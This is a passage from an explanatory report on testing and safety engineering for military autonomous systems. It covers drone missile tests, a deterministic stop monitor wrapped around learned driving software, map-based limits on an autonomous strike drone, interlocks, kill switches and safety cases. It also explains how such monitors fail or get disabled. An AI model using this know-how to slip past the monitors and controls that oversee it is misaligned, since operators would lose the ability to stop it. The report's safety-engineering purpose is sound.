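| Flights with inert missiles, from February 2026 | How the aircraft handled with a missile attached, and whether it carried out operators' commands correctly | Release of the missile |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | An operator's order to fire, and a launch from under the wing | A real target |
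| Control from an F-22 fighter, October 2026 | One pilot giving orders to one drone in flight | Several drones at once, or a real fight |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | A launch from an internal weapons bay | A real target |

In the July test, the YFQ-44A's software received data on a target's position and movement. An operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, Anduril told Breaking Defense. The target existed only as data, so there was no aircraft for the missile to hit. Breaking Defense called the missile a live munition, but an Air Force spokesperson told Military Times that it was inert. Both could be right, because a missile can have a working motor and no explosive warhead.

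D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reported that the November shot took place over the Navy's China Lake range in the Mojave Desert, again at a digital target. It was the programme's first launch from an internal bay, which poses a different hazard from a launch under the wing because the missile has to drop clear of the bay without striking the aircraft.

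A digital target is a sensible choice for a first shot because no second aircraft has to fly nearby, and testers can place the target so that the missile heads for empty ground. The U.S. Air Force's release on the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, describes a "deliberate, phased test progression" and says the shot gave engineers real data for checking their models. Every later simulated shot depends on those models, which is a good reason to fire early.

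But a digital target provides little evidence that the missile's own radar can find and follow a real aircraft. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Turkish and Australian uncrewed jets had already fired at physical target drones in December 2025, and that the Australian missile hit its target.

None of these shots tested whether the system, or the person commanding it, could tell an enemy from a friend, because the target was already labelled as a target. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also launched its missile correctly, so a successful launch is no evidence that a system will avoid the kind of error that killed that crew. The Air Force says that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. The operator's judgement and the information behind it will therefore need their own tests in crowded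 airspace.

The October test came closer to this. An F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A, whose onboard software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In footage Anduril released in September, the drone flew in formation with F-35s, but their pilots gave it no orders. The October flight is good evidence that the link and the software work, but weak evidence that a pilot can manage several drones under fire.

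The Air Force ordered both jets into production in June 2026, before either had fired a missile. Faults found in later missile firings may therefore need fixing on aircraft already being built.

### What operational testing adds

Developmental testers know a machine too well to use it like ordinary soldiers. For example, they know about the blind spot in front of the supply vehicle's bumper, so they don't kneel there. An operational test gives the vehicle to a logistics unit with only its normal training. Soldiers may keep well away from the vehicle in the first week, but some will be leaning on it to eat lunch by the fourth, so the test should run long enough for people to get used to it.

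Some programmes involve users before formal operational testing. Experimental units at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada are already assessing the uncrewed jets, and in September 2026 the Air Force was preparing to try them in the Emerald Flag exercise, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

Realistic threats are harder to provide than realistic users. For the supply vehicle, a team playing the enemy could jam the radio, put uniformed dummies in the road and paint patterns on walls. The team should be free to improvise, because developers soon prepare for a threat that follows a script. Even then, nobody knows exactly what a real enemy would do, and the Department of Defense points out that adversaries hide their plans and mislead observers.

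The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires evaluators to consider how often a system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They must also assess how easy it is to use and what its errors could cause. The manual includes workload, but defines it as the amount of work the system can handle. A vehicle that can easily make 40 deliveries a day may still exhaust its supervisor, so testers have to measure the supervisor's workload separately.

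### Testing the human and the machine together

Testers need to measure different things depending on the human's part in each decision. The Department of Defense recommends different tests for systems with a human in, on or out of the loop, and the supply vehicle needs all of them.

| The human's part | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: the system waits for a human decision | The vehicle asks for permission to move off | Whether the screen shows the supervisor enough to answer correctly |
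| On the loop: a human watches and can step in | The supervisor monitors four vehicles | Whether the vehicle alerts her to a problem, and whether she responds in time |
| Out of the loop: the system acts alone | Emergency braking | Whether the vehicle acts reliably and stays within its orders |

A supervisor can only spot odd behaviour if she knows what normal behaviour looks like. To measure this, testers can freeze a simulated run without warning, blank the screen and ask her what each vehicle is about to do. A high overall score can include poor results in unusual situations, which is when the army most needs her. For example, if she answers 34 of 40 questions correctly, including all 30 about routine driving, she has answered only four of the ten about unusual situations correctly.

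Learned software can make a system's behaviour harder to predict. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that new tactics a system learns in training may improve its performance but make operators reluctant to use it. For example, a vehicle might save four minutes by reversing down a side track. If the supervisor doesn't expect this, she may stop the vehicle every time and lose more than the four minutes it would have saved. The think tank recommends that developers make systems explainable to operators from an early stage. It also recommends that testers, operators and programme offices keep revising the test measures together, because technical scores may not match performance in the field.

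Testers can check whether supervisors notice trouble by planting faults and recording how many the supervisors catch, how long each one takes them, and how often they step in when nothing is wrong. The faults must be rare, because a supervisor who gets one every ten minutes will stay more alert than she would on a quiet night in the third month of a deployment. Spreading 20 faults over 20 shifts takes longer but gives a better measure of how supervisors perform on deployment.

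She also has to act in time, and testers can calculate how long she has. Suppose a loaded vehicle is heading for a collapsed bridge 100 metres ahead at 8 metres per second, and its sensors have not detected the gap. It needs 16 metres to brake, so the brakes must come on within 84 metres, or 10.5 seconds. The video arrives two seconds late, and her command takes another half second to reach the vehicle. That leaves her eight seconds to notice the problem and decide.

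If one supervisor response in ten takes longer than nine seconds, the vehicle goes off the bridge at least one time in ten, even if an average of five seconds makes the design look safe. Testers should therefore report the slow responses as well as the average. They should also repeat the measurement with one, two and four vehicles on the screen, and again at the end of a night shift, because extra vehicles and tiredness both slow supervisors down.

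The Department of Defense also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. Eye tracking, for instance, could show that a supervisor had not looked at the third vehicle for four minutes. This could help explain why she missed a fault, but whether she stopped the vehicle in time is a better measure of safety.

### Safety rules when nobody is aboard

Some people think the rules make testing slower than it needs to be. CNAS recommends broadening test safety policies to suit AI-enabled and autonomous systems, to make testing more efficient. It accepts that the failure of a large system can still be costly and disrupt operations, but argues that "the risk to human lives is different from traditional crewed systems".

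There is a good case for accepting more risk in uncrewed flight tests, because many precautions in crewed tests exist to protect the pilot. When the YFQ-42A crashed in April, the programme lost an aircraft but nobody was hurt. The Air Force says these jets cost about a third as much as an F-35A, or roughly $28 million each. That is expensive, but a programme can budget for losing one or two. Slow testing can also lead to deaths. If attacks on a supply route kill a lorry driver every four months, finishing trials of an uncrewed replacement a year earlier could save three drivers.

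However, removing the crew does not protect the people who work around the vehicle. On the test track, somebody has to walk out and reset the dummy after each run, about 300 times a day. If the vehicle creeps forward unexpectedly during one in 10,000 resets, it will do so with a person in front of it about once every 33 days. Mechanics have to approach it after a breakdown, often before anyone knows what the software is doing. A chase vehicle follows a few metres behind with two people inside. An uncrewed trial may therefore put more people in danger than a crewed one, and none of them can steer the vehicle.

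The accident record supports this. The support-boat captain who went overboard, the Navy official whose fingers were partly severed and the boy in the Cessna were all near uncrewed machines during tests.

A crew also protects people outside the vehicle, since a driver who sees a mechanic near the wheels does not pull away. The Department of Defense notes that safety is harder to ensure when human oversight is remote or delayed, and when tests take place near bystanders or valuable property. Removing the driver can therefore increase the risk to people nearby, even though it reduces the risk to the driver.

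The Department of Defense also warns against two habits that looser rules might encourage. In a "fail fast" culture, impatient developers produce fragile solutions that later fail in dangerous ways. In a "fly-fix-fly" approach, teams fix safety faults only after they have caused a failure. In both cases, a crash reveals one fault, and the team may then treat the repair as proof that the machine is safe. If a supply vehicle hits a dummy in dust and the team retrains its detector, the vehicle may still miss people lying down. Any undiscovered faults will also remain in the next step, when soldiers may replace the dummies.

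Yet the Department of Defense does not expect testers to avoid all failures. It accepts that tests of autonomous systems often have to begin before anyone fully understands the hazards, and that experiments with unproven technology carry higher technical risk, which teams should acknowledge and document. Destroying a vehicle on an empty track can be a cheap way to learn about the system. It becomes fly-fix-fly when the team could have found the fault by analysis, or when it moves on without considering what other problems the crash might point to.

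The think tank's argument therefore holds for only some steps of a trial. The rules should depend on who is within reach of the machine, rather than on whether it is built to carry a crew. With the track fenced and empty, testers could reasonably skip some of the speed increments and drive the supply vehicle until something breaks. As soon as someone walks out to reset a dummy, the full precautions should apply, including a switch that cuts power to the wheels. By the same rule, the YFQ-44A could fly alone over the desert under looser limits, but once an F-22 joined it in October, a pilot's life was at risk again.

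## Keeping people and equipment out of harm when the AI fails

A fence and a safety driver protect people during trials, but in service the supply vehicle will have neither, and its detector will sometimes miss someone. Whether that person gets hurt depends on the vehicle's brakes, other sensors and speed, and on the layout of the road. Engineers can analyse all of these without understanding how the detector works.

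### Which protection to try first

MIL-STD-882E ranks protective measures. Designers should first look for a design that doesn't have the hazard, or that at least makes it less dangerous. Next they should add safety devices, and after that warnings. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last. The supply vehicle could use every kind:

| Measure | A soldier on the road | A loader at the unloading point | A parked tanker |
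|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | Vehicles have their own track | A crane lifts the cargo off, so nobody stands near the wheels | The route goes nowhere near fuel |
| Add engineered protection | A stop device has its own range sensor | Opening the cargo bed locks the wheels | Concrete blocks stand between the road and the tankers |
| Warn | The vehicle sounds a horn | A buzzer sounds before the wheels turn | An alarm alerts the tanker's crew |
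| Rely on procedure and training | Soldiers keep 5 metres away | Loaders wait for the supervisor's signal | Crews park behind a painted line |

Measures higher in the table depend on fewer things going right. A concrete block works in fog, during jamming and at the end of a night shift, but a horn works only if the person hears it over a generator, understands it and can move. If a vehicle travelling at 8 metres per second sounds its horn from 26 metres away, the person has about three seconds to get clear, which does not help a casualty lying in the road.

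People also forget procedures. Suppose loaders forget to wait for the signal in one unloading out of 50. With 20 vehicles unloading twice a day, that happens five or six times a week. A latch that locks the wheels whenever the cargo bed is open protects a loader who has forgotten the rule. The army still needs the buzzer and the rule, because a loader may close the bed, which unlocks the wheels, and then go behind the vehicle to pick up a strap.

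A separate track is the best measure on the list, but it may not be practical. It could take months to build, and an enemy could mine it knowing that few soldiers would walk there and notice. The army might reasonably accept the shared road and spend its money on the stop device. But it should be able to explain why it rejected the track, because warnings and rules are always cheaper and a hurried programme will tend to start with them. Shield AI put warning stickers near its V-BAT drone's propeller after one injury, but the propeller later injured someone else.

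The Military Aviation Authority wants military aircraft to be designed so that safety depends as little on AI as practicable. This is probably the most useful instruction in its guidance, because learned components are hard to verify.

### A simple monitor with control of the brakes

The stop device, a separately verified monitor, is an example of runtime assurance. It could work like this:

1. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the distance to the nearest object ahead from its own range sensor, and the speed from the wheels.
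2. It calculates how much road the vehicle would need if braking began at the next check instead of this one. Fully loaded at 8 metres per second, the vehicle would travel 0.8 metres before the next check, 4 metres in the half-second before the brakes take hold, and 16 metres while braking. With the 2-metre gap in front of a person, that makes 22.8 metres.
3. If the object is further away than that, the monitor does nothing and the driving software stays in control.
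4. If the object is nearer, the monitor takes over the brakes and stops the vehicle.
5. The vehicle stays still until a sensor that covers the ground in front of the bumper shows that it is clear.

In normal operation, the monitor does not need to intervene. If the detector finds a soldier 45 metres away, the vehicle slows down long before it is 22.8 metres from him.

Now suppose the driving software fails completely and heads for the soldier at full speed. At some check, the monitor finds him less than 22.8 metres away. At the check before, he was more than 22.8 metres away, and the vehicle has since moved 0.8 metres, so at least 22 metres remain. Braking now takes 20 metres, which leaves the 2-metre gap. The argument is the same for any driving software, learned or hand-written, good or bad. (A real monitor would also allow for the vehicle speeding up between checks.)

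The argument assumes that the range sensor detects the soldier, he stands still, the brakes slow the loaded vehicle by at least 2 metres per second every second, and the driving software cannot override the monitor. Engineers can check each of these assumptions by conventional means, and none of them concerns the neural network. The monitor can therefore limit the harm from the network even though nobody can fully verify it.

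The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, and says a wrapper can work with any algorithm that connects to it properly, however complex. The army can therefore retrain the detector every month without verifying the monitor again, but it still has to check how often the monitor has to act with the new detector. If the monitor fails once in every 100 times it has to act, a detector that misses twice as many people will cause twice as many collisions.

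The Military Aviation Authority also recommends monitors developed with traditional techniques. It says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the risks of AI if the surrounding design lacks this kind of protection.

The Department of Defense lists machine learning as one way a monitor might find anomalies. A learned program that detects an odd vibration could give mechanics a useful early warning. But if it controlled the brakes, the army would have a second component that nobody could fully verify.

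### Where the monitor fails

The monitor can react only to what its sensor detects. If the sensor's beam is 60 centimetres above the road, it will pass over a soldier lying down, who is perhaps 30 centimetres high, and the monitor will register a clear road. Designers could lower the beam to 20 centimetres, but it would then pick up ruts and clumps of grass, which could stop the vehicle needlessly. Each vehicle covers about 200 kilometres a day, so one needless stop every 50 kilometres would mean four a day, any of which could happen on a road under fire.

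Mud on the sensor is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a blocked sensor and an empty road can both produce no echo. One remedy is to fix a small reflector to the vehicle's frame, at the edge of the sensor's view. If the reflector's echo disappears, the monitor registers the sensor as blocked and can slow the vehicle down.

Like the driving software, the monitor can underestimate the stopping distance. On wet clay, a loaded vehicle might need 32 metres to stop instead of 16, so a monitor that assumes 16 would act too late. The designers can always assume the worst grip, which makes the vehicle slow on dry roads, or they can have the vehicle repeat the depot's braking check after rain.

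Even with perfect sensors, somebody has to define the safety limit, and the Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define one that depends on many quantities and check it in real time. For the supply vehicle, the main difficulty is that people move. At full speed and load, the vehicle takes 4.5 seconds to stop, including the half-second delay. In that time, a soldier running at 3 metres per second covers 13.5 metres. To allow for anyone suddenly running into the vehicle's path, the monitor would have to brake for everyone within 13.5 metres of that path, so the vehicle could hardly ever pass soldiers at full speed. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle stops in 1.5 seconds and the distance falls to 4.5 metres. The army's requirement already limits the vehicle to that speed within 5 metres of anyone, so the monitor could enforce that limit.

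The most important limit on a weapon is often one that no simple sensor can check, such as firing only at enemies. A monitor can check where a missile is pointing, how high the target is flying and how many shots the battery has fired, but to identify an enemy it would have to solve the same problem as the software it monitors. A rule against firing at anything approaching a friendly airbase might have saved the Tornado in 2003, but it would also have given a real anti-radiation missile a safe route to the battery.

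Sometimes every option is unsafe, since stopping can be dangerous under fire and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. By that definition, an armed weapon is in a safe state while it engages a target, but not while it is in storage.

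It is simpler for a person to choose between two fixed responses before the trip than to build a monitor that can assess the situation, which would soon be as complicated as the driving software. In normal mode the vehicle stops, and in under-fire mode it slows to 2 metres per second and continues to the next cover, stopping only for something directly in its path. Engineers can verify both responses. The remaining danger is that someone may forget to switch the vehicle back to normal mode before it reaches the unloading point.

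### Limits on place

Geographic limits are among the easiest to verify, because the software compares the machine's position with a line on a map and doesn't have to recognise anything. GA-ASI, General Atomics' aircraft company, has reported that its MQ-20 Avenger drone obeyed operator-set "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones throughout a demonstration flight.

A Swedish trial in January 2026 applied a limit of this kind to a drone that chose its own target. The drone detected several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it, according to InternetUA's *Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль і вразив її* (2026). People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot with a working radio link stood by throughout but never took over. The drone relied on a map drawn by humans,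 according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

The drone was part of ALMA, a BAE Systems Bofors project to build cheap autonomous attack drones, and the Swedish start-up Scaleout supplied its software, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026).

This division of work is sensible because a person can decide that everything in a valley is hostile, or at least that no friendly soldier is there, and the software can then search it without a radio link. But the map protects only people outside the valley. If a friendly ambulance enters by mistake, its safety depends entirely on the recognition software.

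One successful strike is also weak evidence that a drone will attack only inside the boundary on its map. Testers would learn more by placing a more valuable target just outside the boundary and seeing whether the drone leaves it alone. They could then put something the drone must not attack inside the boundary, next to a real target.

A machine can keep to a boundary only as accurately as it can estimate its own position. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test at Karlskoga in Sweden that may have been a separate flight, because it used a different drone, the Airolit S1. Satellite positions drifted, and the drone lost sight of its target at times. By averaging many images, the software still located targets to within 1 to 2 metres, although estimates from single images were up to 5% out, which would be 10 metres at a distance of 200 metres. Jamming could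 cause much larger errors. If a drone without satellite navigation worked out its position from its own movement, with an error of 1% of the distance flown, it could be 50 metres from its estimated position after the 5 kilometres that Scaleout's test covered.

When this drone lost its target, it flew to the target's last known position and searched there. That helps the mission, but someone else may have arrived in the meantime. For example, if an ambulance has parked where a similar-looking command vehicle was, the drone could attack the ambulance.

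The boundary on where a drone may attack should be in separate, fixed software, so that an update to the AI model can change what the drone recognises but never the boundary. Scaleout says its platform can push updated models to a whole swarm of drones without manual intervention, and its chief executive regards constant updating as a lasting advantage.

A boundary also has to be set well inside the area kept clear of people, because a machine may fail while crossing it. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs about 40 metres to turn back, even in a steep turn. If it loses all control at a height of 100 metres, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands up to 90 metres further on. If it loses only its engine at that height and glides 10 metres for every metre it drops, it could land a kilometre away.

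### Stops, arming interlocks and lost links

An emergency stop button is much less useful in the last seconds before a collision than when a machine is doing something wrong slowly. Suppose a loader sees the supply vehicle heading for a colleague, fully loaded and at full speed. She takes one second to press a remote button, and the brakes take another half-second to respond. The vehicle travels 12 metres before it starts to brake and 28 metres in total before it stops, so it hits her colleague if he was 20 metres away when she saw it.

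The button has to apply the brakes as well as switch off the motor, because a vehicle without power can still roll downhill. Lorries solve this well by having springs apply the parking brake whenever the air pressure holding it off is lost.

An emergency stop works only if someone can activate it. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* describes a scenario in which one team controls several armed vehicles from an armoured vehicle several kilometres away. At that distance the stop command has to go by radio, which an enemy can jam. Designers can instead make the vehicles move only while they receive a continuous "safe to move" signal. Jamming then cannot prevent a stop, but an enemy with a cheap transmitter can stop the whole fleet. That risk is acceptable on a test range but probably not in an ambush.

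Flight termination is the equivalent for aircraft. If a drone heads out of the test area, a safety officer sends a command that shuts off its engine or destroys it in the air. The receiver should have its own battery and antenna, so that the fault that sent the drone off course doesn't also disable the receiver. The wreckage still falls, so the officer has to act while the drone is far enough inside the range for all of it to land on empty ground. In service there may be no empty ground below, and an enemy may try to copy the termination command. The Military Aviation Authority nevertheless includes kill switches and manual overrides among the measures that may be needed for drones whose AI leaves a gap in assurance.

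Arming interlocks prevent a weapon from firing by accident. The Department of Defense recommends connecting power to weapons as late as practical, so that a drone that crashes on take-off doesn't hit its own base with a live warhead. It also recommends that firing require at least two independent messages in the right order. Each message should result from a separate action, and at least one should come from outside the machine carrying the weapon, so that a single stuck switch or software fault can't fire it.

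These interlocks do not stop a wrong decision. The Patriot crews fired deliberately, so a second message would only have confirmed their mistake. The timing of the messages also matters for an autonomous weapon. In the Swedish trial, a person pressed a button at the start, before the drone had found anything to attack. If that press counted as the outside message, it ensured that somebody wanted the mission to happen but did not check the choice of target.

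Some units also need weapons ready at once and will not want to wait for power. Once a weapon is armed, the interlock no longer protects anyone. A drone that doesn't find a target may return with a live bomb and perhaps battle damage. The Department of Defense advises treating an uncrewed machine as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state. It also warns that a returning machine may carry contamination or hazardous devices. The army should therefore inspect a vehicle that has been out of contact at a separate site, away from people and fuel.

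In 2007, the Department of Defense compared its 30 safety principles with existing policy and found that 12 appeared in neither its own policies nor those of the armed services. These included delaying power to weapons, requiring two messages to fire, and being able to abort to a safe state. A later edition, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), still divides the principles into those for managing a programme, operating a system and designing it.

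Designers also have to choose what the machine does when it loses its command link. The 2007 guide calls for a "pre-determined and expected" state, but every choice leaves some danger:

| Behaviour after losing the link | Where it works well | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | In the depot yard | The vehicle blocks a road under fire, or stops beside a burning tanker |
| Carry on with the task | On an empty road, for a short gap | Nobody can intervene if something else goes wrong |
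| Go to the next marked stopping place | On a road with several such places | An enemy who knows the places can wait there |
| Return to base | For a drone with fuel to spare | An enemy can follow it home |

An enemy can also learn the behaviour that friendly soldiers expect, and then trigger it by jamming. The army could vary the stopping places from day to day, as long as it tells its own soldiers.

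If the vehicle waits five seconds before reacting to a lost link, it travels 40 metres without anyone able to control it, but if it reacts after half a second, it may stop at every bend where a hill blocks the signal. When the link returns, old commands may arrive all at once, so the vehicle should discard any command more than a second or two old and request a new one.

### How far away is far enough

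The simplest estimate of the supply vehicle's hazard area is the distance it travels before the monitor can stop it. An empty vehicle at 8 metres per second covers 4 metres during the half-second delay. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 metres, for a total of 12. A full load doubles the braking distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance, empty | Stopping distance, fully loaded |
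|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.5 m | 2 m |
| 4 m/s | 4 m | 6 m |
| 6 m/s | 7.5 m | 12 m |
| 8 m/s | 12 m | 20 m |

Slowing from 8 to 2 metres per second cuts a loaded vehicle's stopping distance tenfold, from 20 metres to 2. Few other measures could achieve as much for so little money. If the steering might fail as well, the hazard area widens to a half-circle in front of the vehicle, covering about 630 square metres at full speed and about 6 at 2 metres per second. These figures assume that the brakes work. If they don't, only a barrier or an uphill slope will stop the vehicle, and people should not be standing downhill of it.

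A falling drone can hit people over a much larger area, so it makes more sense to calculate a rate of casualties than a safe distance. The expected number of casualties per hour is:

failure rate × lethal area × people per square metre

Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flying hours and hits anyone in the 20 square metres where it comes down. It flies over land with 500 people per square kilometre, or 0.0005 per square metre. The expected number of casualties per flying hour is then 0.0001 × 20 × 0.0005 = 0.000001, or one in a million hours. Over a camp 20 times as densely populated, it is one in 50,000 hours.

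A fleet of 20 such drones, each flying ten hours a day, logs 73,000 hours a year. If it flew only over the ordinary land, it would cause about one casualty every 14 years, compared with about three every two years if it flew only over the camp. If the drones spend just 5% of their time over the camp, that time accounts for about half of the total risk. Moving the flight path away from the tents would nearly halve the casualties without changing the software.

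The formula is only as accurate as its inputs. If Shield AI's V-BAT fleet crashed at least once every 360 hours, as the company's published figures suggest, a drone like that would be at least 28 times more dangerous than the one in this example. A warhead that explodes on impact matters even more. If it raises the lethal area from 20 to 1,000 square metres, the camp can expect a casualty every 1,000 flying hours, compared with every 50,000 for an inert drone, which is a strong reason to arm weapons late. Shelter lowers the risk, since people in bunkers are much safer from a falling drone than people in tents.

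US ranges have long used two limits. The Range Commanders Council, which writes common standards for military test ranges, limits the expected casualties among the general public to one in 10,000 missions. It also limits the chance that a mission will seriously injure or kill any particular member of the public to one in a million. On a ten-hour mission over ordinary land, the example drone would reach a tenth of the first limit. Over the crowded camp, it would reach twice the limit. (Ranges allow a higher risk for people whose work the mission requires, so soldiers in the camp might not all count as the public.)

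A flight can meet the limit for the whole public and still exceed the limit for an individual. Suppose the drone circles for ten hours over a plot 100 metres square with one farmer in it. The expected number of casualties is two in a million, far below the limit for the whole public. But all of that risk falls on the farmer, and it is twice what the standard allows for one person.

For British military drones, the Military Aviation Authority accepts a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), and the Authority's notice on AI sets no numerical limit. An international group of aviation regulators developed SORA, which uses a drone's size and speed and the number of people below to assign an initial ground risk class. Each class covers roughly a tenfold range of population density, so flying over the camp would raise the example drone's class by one or two. A higher class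 requires stronger evidence that the drone is reliable. The operator can lower the class, for example by fitting a parachute or keeping people out of the area.

The classes are based on a target of about one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the flight. The example drone just about meets that target over ordinary land, but over the camp its rate is up to 20 times too high. The American limit applies per mission and the SORA target per flight hour, so a short flight over a dense crowd could meet the American limit but not the SORA target. SORA is also designed for civil drones, so an armed drone would need a separate assessment of its warhead.

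### Fuel, ammunition and parked aircraft

The same guide calls for designs that limit the exposure of ordnance and equipment as well as people. Equipment can't move out of the way, but its location is predictable, so the army can protect much of it when laying out the base.

With fuel, most of the damage may come after the collision. Suppose the supply vehicle hits one of ten parked tankers, each worth $300,000, and the fuel spills and catches fire. If the other nine are far enough away, the army loses $300,000, which MIL-STD-882E classes as Marginal. If they are parked side by side and all burn, it loses $3 million, which is Critical even if nobody is hurt. Spacing the tankers apart doesn't prevent the first fire, but it can cut the loss tenfold. The spacing has to account for the slope, because burning fuel runs downhill. A low earth bank around each tanker may help more than another 10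 metres of flat ground.

For ammunition stores, by contrast, military rules generally set the distance between a store and its surroundings in proportion to the cube root of the weight of explosive, with extra allowances for fragments. Eight times as much explosive requires only twice the distance. Splitting 8 tonnes into eight stacks of 1 tonne halves the distance required for each stack, but only if the stacks are far enough apart, or have strong enough walls between them, that one can't set off the next. Otherwise they count as a single stack of 8 tonnes.

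A ground vehicle moving at walking pace might do millions of dollars of damage to a fighter jet in a collision that would only dent a lorry. A line on a digital map protects aircraft poorly because it shifts when the vehicle's position estimate drifts, whereas concrete blocks stay in place. The two measures work best together, because slowing a loaded vehicle from 8 to 2 metres per second before it reaches the blocks reduces the energy they must absorb from 256 to 16 kilojoules.

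The vehicles also endanger each other. If all 20 charge in one row and a battery catches fire, the base could lose its whole supply fleet. The army should charge them in small, spaced-out groups, well away from the ammunition they carry by day. It should also mark places where the vehicles must never stop, such as the road beside the fuel store. Otherwise the monitor's safe action could leave a vehicle with an overheating battery next to the fuel.

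### When there is no room

A test range can keep everyone a kilometre away from a drone, but a forward base might be only 200 metres across. The soldiers inside need fuel and ammunition close by and can't leave whenever a vehicle arrives, and a larger perimeter would need more guards. A commander who insisted on the test range's distances couldn't bring in supply vehicles.

Several measures can partly make up for the missing distance. Earth-filled barriers can stop a slow vehicle and many fragments. The base can hold two days' ammunition instead of ten, which cuts the distance needed by about 40% under the cube-root rule. Deliveries can arrive at night, when most people are under cover, although the detector must then work in the dark.

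Driving slowly is the best substitute, and it is more acceptable in an uncrewed vehicle. At 2 metres per second, the last 400 metres take 200 seconds instead of 50. A lorry driver would be exposed to mortar fire for those extra two and a half minutes, whereas an uncrewed vehicle puts only itself and its cargo at risk until it reaches the people waiting for it. The lower speed also shrinks the hazard area enough to fit between the tents.

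Crews under attack may disable even these measures. A crew that sees the monitor stop an ammunition delivery because of drifting smoke will want to switch the monitor off, and they may be right. If they have no override, they may well cut a wire, and nobody will know to reconnect it. A better design would have an override that lasts ten minutes, records who used it and limits the vehicle to 2 metres per second. Testers should include the override in their trials, because soldiers will use it when they are most tired and when the most people are out in the open.

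## Deciding whether to field the system, and when to test again

By the end of its trials, the army has hazard lists, image tests, simulator runs, track results and a month of real deliveries. Some of this supports fielding the supply vehicle, some doesn't, and nearly all of it applies only under certain conditions. The officer who makes the decision needs a safety case to show how the evidence fits together.

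### A safety case for the supply vehicle

A safety case starts with a claim someone could dispute, such as "the vehicle stops for people", then gives evidence and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists the remaining doubts. Kapusta and colleagues start every case from the same broad claim, that a system will do its job within its scope without unacceptable risk. The team divides this into smaller claims it can support with evidence, and settles in advance how the case will be reviewed and accepted.

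The supply vehicle's main claim is its safety requirement of no more than one failure to stop in 100,000 encounters. The army can't run 300,000 encounters for every software version, so the argument relies on two layers, the detector and the stop device. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses no more than one person in 1,000 | 2,995 encounters without a miss | Hardly any involved people lying down |
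| The stop device fails no more than once in 100 times it has to act | 299 staged emergencies without a failure | All took place in clear air |
| The two fail independently | They have separate sensors, computers and power supplies | Thick dust could blind both |
| A full load stops within 16 metres of braking at top speed | Measured stops on tarmac and dry gravel | Wet clay could double the distance |

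The third claim is the weakest. If the stop device fails whenever the detector does, the same trials support an upper limit of only one failure in 1,000 encounters, which is a hundred times higher than the requirement allows. Separate power supplies are poor evidence that the two devices fail independently, because dust can still get on both sensors.

Besides testing both sensors in dust, the army could narrow the claim. If the vehicle slows to 2 metres per second whenever dust is thick, the high-speed claim needs to cover only clearer air. Narrowing the claim is cheaper than running more trials, but deliveries will take longer in dusty months.

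The detector needs its own, more detailed case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building one, developed at the University of York, that combines standard patterns of argument with a process for gathering the evidence. Its six stages run in parallel with development, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

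| Stage | What the team would have to show for the detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the vehicle needs from the detector, and on which roads |
| Safety requirements | It reports 999 people in 1,000 before they are within 26 metres, including in rain and darkness |
| Data | The images include the people and conditions found on the route |
| Learning | The developer had good reasons for choosing this network and these settings |
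| Verification | It meets the requirements on images that the developer never saw |
| Deployment | It works as well on the vehicle's own computer, and the vehicle can tell when conditions have left its envelope |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a similar component, which detects pedestrians for a car's automatic brakes. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. A fixed list helps reviewers notice missing evidence, but a team can complete it with weak evidence. For example, a data set description would meet the requirement even if the data set had only 200 images of people lying down.

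The data stage is probably the weakest part of the detector's case. The Ministry of Defence wants data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Testers can check the labels for accuracy, but nobody can list every way a soldier might look, so completeness remains a matter of judgement.

AMLAS covers models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and then stop learning. It suits this detector, but not software that keeps learning in service or a language model that turns typed orders into routes.

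### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The people who write a safety case usually want the system fielded. The contractor may not get paid until the army accepts the vehicle, and the programme office has a deadline. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis method, has warned that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to contrary evidence.

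In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had treated it as a paperwork exercise. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. An outside firm was supposed to check the safety case as an independent adviser, but approved it without examining it properly.

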